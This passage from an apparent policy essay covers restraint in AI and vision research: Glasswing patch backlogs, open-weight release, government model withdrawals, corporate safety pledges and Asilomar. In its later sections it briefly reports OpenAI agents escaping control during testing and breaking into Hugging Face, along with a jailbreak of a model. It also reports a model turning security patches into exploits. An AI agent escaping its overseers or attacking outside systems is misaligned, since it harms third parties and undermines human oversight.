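The May figures for reports and patches come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the September ones from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

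Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 flaws, raising the total from 97 to 629. That is about 3.2 a day over 164 days. At that rate they would patch roughly 300 flaws in three months (6% of all those Anthropic had reported by November), 590 in six (12%) and 690 in seven (14%). The 4,458 flaws still unpatched on 2 November would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

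Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a harsher conclusion in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, using the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. The figure of 629 also includes cases in which a maintainer published a fix without replying to Anthropic's report, so it is the better measure of repaired software. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

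The backlog may also be less dangerous than it looks. Outside firms had checked only about 17% of the findings, and the 94% of those they judged valid include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

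Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source volunteers do. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. The open-source count also excludes any fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners have made to their own products. Six months seems long enough for a well-staffed company to make real progress, but far too short for volunteers.

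More reports alone will not help volunteer maintainers much. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, so they get reports sooner but do more of the work.

A patch doesn't protect people until they install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. So defenders need some of the lead time to distribute patches as well as to write them.

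By November, Garrity had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. He takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

When people use Fable through Anthropic's servers, the company can improve its filters, block a customer or switch the model off. An open-weight model's weights are a file that people can download and run on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer can't recall these copies, just as Duke and Microsoft couldn't recall copies of the datasets they withdrew. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

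Some open models refuse very little to begin with. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A staged release can also fail because of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. When the danger is uncertain, a company has good reason to start with restrictions, because it can loosen them later but cannot impose them once the weights are public.

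### How the US government became involved

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and expressly does not create a licence requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The measure disrupted customers everywhere, although Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had not formally tested the model or set a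 threshold for what was too dangerous. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real reason.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It had agreed under pressure from the administration, and Stratfor quoted it as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

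Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily in April, but the June withdrawal was not voluntary. OpenAI's limited release was only partly so, because the company had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* made a similar argument in October.

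Just Security published a more favourable view of the June order, in which its tests for dangerous hacking ability could become the basis of a proper mandatory review. That is plausible, but developers and the public would need to know the tests and thresholds, and the framework is unpublished.

### Publicity, outside research and the choice of users

Critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using claims of danger as publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many academics said OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to attract media attention. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust the company without releasing details.

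Anthropic surely benefited from the publicity, and nine weeks without general sales was a fairly small sacrifice. But AISI's tests and Mozilla's fixes are evidence beyond Anthropic's own word that the capability is real. Anthropic also had a reason to delay publishing details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers, though that excuse weakens as patches spread.

A related complaint is that outside researchers can't check a model they don't have. VentureBeat raised this about GPT-2 in 2019, and EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. Gokaslan and colleagues added that defenders need strong text generators because these were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI partly answered these concerns by sharing larger versions with selected research partners. Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview and let outsiders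 test it. These measures help, but researchers who rely on the company for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

The developer also decides who gets protected first. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were very large companies, some of which compete with smaller firms that had no access. Anthropic could reply that fixing Microsoft's or Apple's software protects far more people than fixing a small company's, and that it later added hospitals, utilities and open-source maintainers. This justifies its first choices reasonably well but does not explain why Anthropic should make them.

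*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to select early users. Such a board could include critics and small organisations, and auditors would not have to fear losing access after an unfavourable report. For GPT-5.6, the federal government did the vetting instead. The government is more accountable to voters than a company is, but it buys AI for its own military and has punished a developer for refusing its terms. Just Security warned that the June order could empower both the White House and the industry. Organisations that criticise both would be the least likely to gain early access under such an arrangement.

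## What the cases have in common and where the two fields differ

Researchers, conferences, publishers and companies have tried many kinds of restraint since 2018, with mixed results. The table compares sixteen cases using the same questions. It leaves out the pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the second half of 2026, which are too recent to judge.

| Restraint | Who could enforce it | Cost of keeping it | Substitutes | How it could end | Legal backing | Verdict |
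|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC after withdrawal | Nobody at first | Lost comparisons | Copies, derivatives, other datasets | Anyone could ignore it | Weak licence terms | Never formed by 2020 |
| NeurIPS bar on withdrawn data | Program chairs | Low | Other benchmarks | New conference rules | None | Held in two 2020 cases |
| NeurIPS impact statements | Program chairs | Low | Checklist | New conference rules | None | Eroded in 2021 |
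| Refusing papers over harmful uses | Editors, publishers | Disputes with authors | Other journals | Each editor's choice | None | Never formed |
| Redmon's refusal to do vision research | Only Redmon | Work he loved | At least six other groups | His own choice | None | Never formed in the field |
| Google and Facebook withholding face search | Each company | A possible product | Clearview, PimEyes | A launch | Illinois privacy act | Held until at least late 2023 |
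| Facebook closing face tagging | Meta | A popular feature | Tagging by hand | A new feature | Illinois privacy act | Eroded in part since 2024 |
| IBM leaving general-purpose face recognition | IBM | Unclear | Many suppliers | A new product | None | Held as worded |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Amazon | Low | Specialist suppliers | New terms of service | None | Eroded in scope |
| Microsoft's limit on US police | Microsoft | Low | Specialist suppliers | New terms of service | None | Held |
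| Axon keeping face matching off body cameras | Axon | High, since police are its main customers | Other face recognition tools | A company decision | None | Eroded in 2025 |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Google | Rising with defence contracts | Rival suppliers | Deletion | None | Eroded in 2025 |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic | The Pentagon's business | OpenAI, Google, xAI | Only with Anthropic's consent | Contract, with courts divided | Held by Anthropic alone |
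| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Possibly high, never tested | Rival models | A new policy version | None | Eroded in 2026 |
| Staged release of GPT-2 | OpenAI | Low | A student copy after six months | Publication, which was permanent | None | Held for nine months |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Nine weeks of general sales | Rival models within months | Wider access | Government pressure from June 2026 | Held for the riskiest uses |

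Restraint held in seven of the sixteen cases, eroded in six and never formed in three. These totals overstate its success, because in six of the seven cases where it held, companies were only keeping to their own decisions. Microsoft, for instance, kept its limit on police sales while most suppliers went on selling to police. Only the NeurIPS rule clearly worked as a norm for a whole field.

### Five explanations for why restraint lasts

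Restraint spreads most reliably when someone controls something people want and will withhold it from those who break the rule. NeurIPS is the best example of such a gatekeeper. Hundreds of papers still used DukeMTMC data in 2020, but two teams deleted their results once NeurIPS made acceptance depend on doing so. Microsoft's limit on police sales fits this explanation worst, because it lasted six years even though no outsider could have punished the company for dropping it. A gatekeeper can also discourage restraint. The Pentagon, which has far more power over its suppliers than NeurIPS has over researchers, punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction.

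Microsoft had not been selling face recognition to police, so its promise not to do so cost it little, which helps explain why it kept the promise. Axon, which depends on sales to police, was testing face recognition on officers' cameras by the end of 2025. Anthropic is an exception to this pattern, because it kept its limits on military use even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue.

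NeurIPS is also a fairly clean test of whether narrow, checkable rules last longer, since its organisers had the same powers over both of its rules. They dropped the separate impact statement after a year but later wrote the easily checked bar on withdrawn datasets into the conference's code of ethics. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause fits this pattern worst, because it was more precise than almost anything else in the table and still did not last.

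Even a promise that is easy to keep and to check can fail if nobody enforces it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause, which makes that case the best support for the idea that restraint lasts when few rivals can do what a company is holding back from doing. Face search fits the idea worst, because Google went on withholding it even after Clearview and PimEyes had removed much of the practical effect of its decision. Competition therefore seems to be a better explanation of whether restraint works than of whether it lasts.

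The last explanation is that norms survive when they become law. The Clearview case supports it best, because the company claimed in 2020 to limit its own sales and a court settlement made that limit binding in 2022. The promise to pause fits this explanation badly too. California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January 2026, does not require anyone to promise a pause, and Anthropic dropped its promise the next month.

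Sixteen cases can't settle which of these explanations is right. All sixteen became public, so the table would miss a company that quietly broke a promise or a laboratory that quietly dropped a project. Three of the rows are about Anthropic, so they are not independent. Several possible causes also changed at about the same time. When Google deleted its pledge in February 2025, its competitors had begun selling to the military, and a new US administration had just revoked earlier federal requirements on AI safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. Either change alone could explain the deletion.

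### How far AI companies keep their promises

Studies that score many developers at once avoid the problem of picking famous cases. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

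Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies received zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would still get zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible, so the study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check these promises than that companies broke them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of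 choice.

Stelling and colleagues also describe how clauses about competitors can weaken standards across a whole industry. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous act. If another company releases a model that can do the same, the threshold no longer applies to Meta's model, and releasing that model makes the next company's look even less exceptional. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the usual defence that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

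*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of erosion. It tracks 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less prominent place. The companies also added 173 commitments. If those additions count as changes, weakenings make up slightly less than half of the total.

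Companies were also less open about weakened commitments, failing to clearly identify 70% of them in their published explanations, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. California's law has not obviously helped. It requires a company to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but not to list every commitment that changed. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards, but these are too few revisions to show a trend. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that companies were less open about weakened commitments.

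The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none received an overall grade above C+. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several panel members share its worries. The grades are therefore best treated as opinions, but anyone can check the claim about pause pledges by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

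### When a broken promise becomes a lawsuit

California has begun to test whether companies can be held legally accountable for promises they made voluntarily. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing a coding model, and that OpenAI denied it. The state itself sued OpenAI on 16 November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *OpenAI sued by California, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

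Bonta relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If he wins, a public safety promise could become enforceable without a new AI law. That would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

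### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Much of the restraint in the table concerned what to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes judging such decisions by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse.

Publication most helps people who can use a result but could not have found it themselves, such as Clearview's founder, who built face search from academic papers. It makes little difference to attackers who could have made the discovery themselves or who could not apply it. Who benefits also depends on what researchers publish, since code helps people with modest skills, while trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

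Defenders benefit from published research only if a good defence exists and can spread easily. Software often meets both conditions, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. By their criteria, face recognition calls for particular caution, because people can't easily change their faces.

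Openness was considered the safest approach to software flaws, but Claude Mythos has made that less certain. When a model finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, the usual case for prompt disclosure is weaker, and restricting the model for a while makes more sense.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the same result anyway. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is a sensible way to choose a rule for a conference, but Redmon's experience shows that it is less useful for predicting what one researcher's refusal will achieve.

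Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as providing a check on powerful companies. Mistral, a French developer that scored last in the *AI Safety Index*, told Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument because it releases its models' weights, but outside researchers who depend on a company for access have made much the same complaint.

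### What may make restraint easier in frontier AI

Vision research was cheap to copy, as the later versions of YOLO show. Few organisations can afford the computing power a frontier model needs, so nobody could copy one as cheaply as two students copied GPT-2 in 2019.

Frontier AI has few leading developers, which makes an agreement easier to reach and monitor. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three developers and 39% with nine, the number of developers in the *AI Safety Index*.

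A developer can also keep a model's weights private, whereas Duke and Microsoft had already let others download their datasets. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so the lack of public evidence on weight security is worrying.

Finally, frontier developers may suffer some of the harm themselves. Vision conferences became strict about late reviews, which disrupted them directly, but not about surveillance, which mostly affected outsiders. By contrast, OpenAI's runaway agents compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. Shared danger gives every developer a reason to want restraint, although each would still gain most if only the others slowed down.

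### What may make it harder

The most obvious difference is how much money the companies risked. Amazon and Microsoft had little police business to lose, whereas Anthropic risked a large part of its revenue when it refused the Pentagon. Microsoft's long record with police sales is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when most of its business is at stake.

Governments are also more involved in frontier AI. No state treated progress on pedestrian tracking benchmarks as a race it had to win, but both Google and Anthropic have argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI. This national competition makes agreement harder even among companies that say they want it. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped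 together under verifiable terms; none offered to stop first.

Most frontier research happens inside companies, where no conference can refuse to publish it. Reviewers noticed the DukeMTMC results because the researchers had to submit a paper. An AI company usually writes its own safety standards, tests its own models and interprets the results. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The California complaint, as Xinhua describes it, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court has yet to rule on this. If the allegation is true, outside reviewers had no chance to object to the undisclosed incidents.

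The small number of leading AI companies is an advantage only for short delays, because open models are three to seven months behind. Even if the leaders all agreed, they could delay a capability by just a few months on their own. A year's delay would also need the cooperation of the companies behind them, including Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 many of them agreed to postpone some potentially hazardous experiments with this recombinant DNA. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could proceed safely, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on their discussions.

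The case is strong evidence that a gatekeeper matters. Every institution that received NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) explain in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The rules were also fairly easy to check, because they sorted experiments by risk and matched them with four levels of physical containment. Following them had drawbacks. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow research, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But scientists could continue most of their work under the rules, which was much easier to accept than giving it up.

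Asilomar fits less well with the idea that restraint depends on having few capable rivals, because many laboratories could do the experiments. Coordination seems to have made up for this. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both Europe and the United States.

The threat of legislation influenced scientists before any law existed. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg, one of the organisers, recalling that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Congress never imposed such restrictions, which *Pathogen Security* credits to the scientists' early action. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, even private companies, which received no NIH money, complied voluntarily.

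Cities did pass laws, so that account is incomplete. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) shows that Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 and then wrote its own rules. Ninety Boston-area communities had followed by 2024. These rules covered companies that the NIH could not regulate. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was negotiating with Cambridge over a larger plant. Biogen's president was soon taking water samples from the sewers and answering questions from city officials. Biotechnology companies nevertheless came to value local regulation, because clear rules made it safer to invest in a laboratory.

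Loosening a rule is not always a failure. The NIH later relaxed parts of its guidelines because experience showed that the early fears had been greatly overstated. Anthropic had much weaker grounds for dropping its promise to pause, since its tests were becoming less able to rule out danger at the time.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NIH, because the leading companies pay for their own research and no single funder can cut them off. State governments are a closer parallel to Cambridge and the other Boston communities. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws while Congress has not, and they too can bind companies that no scientific body controls.
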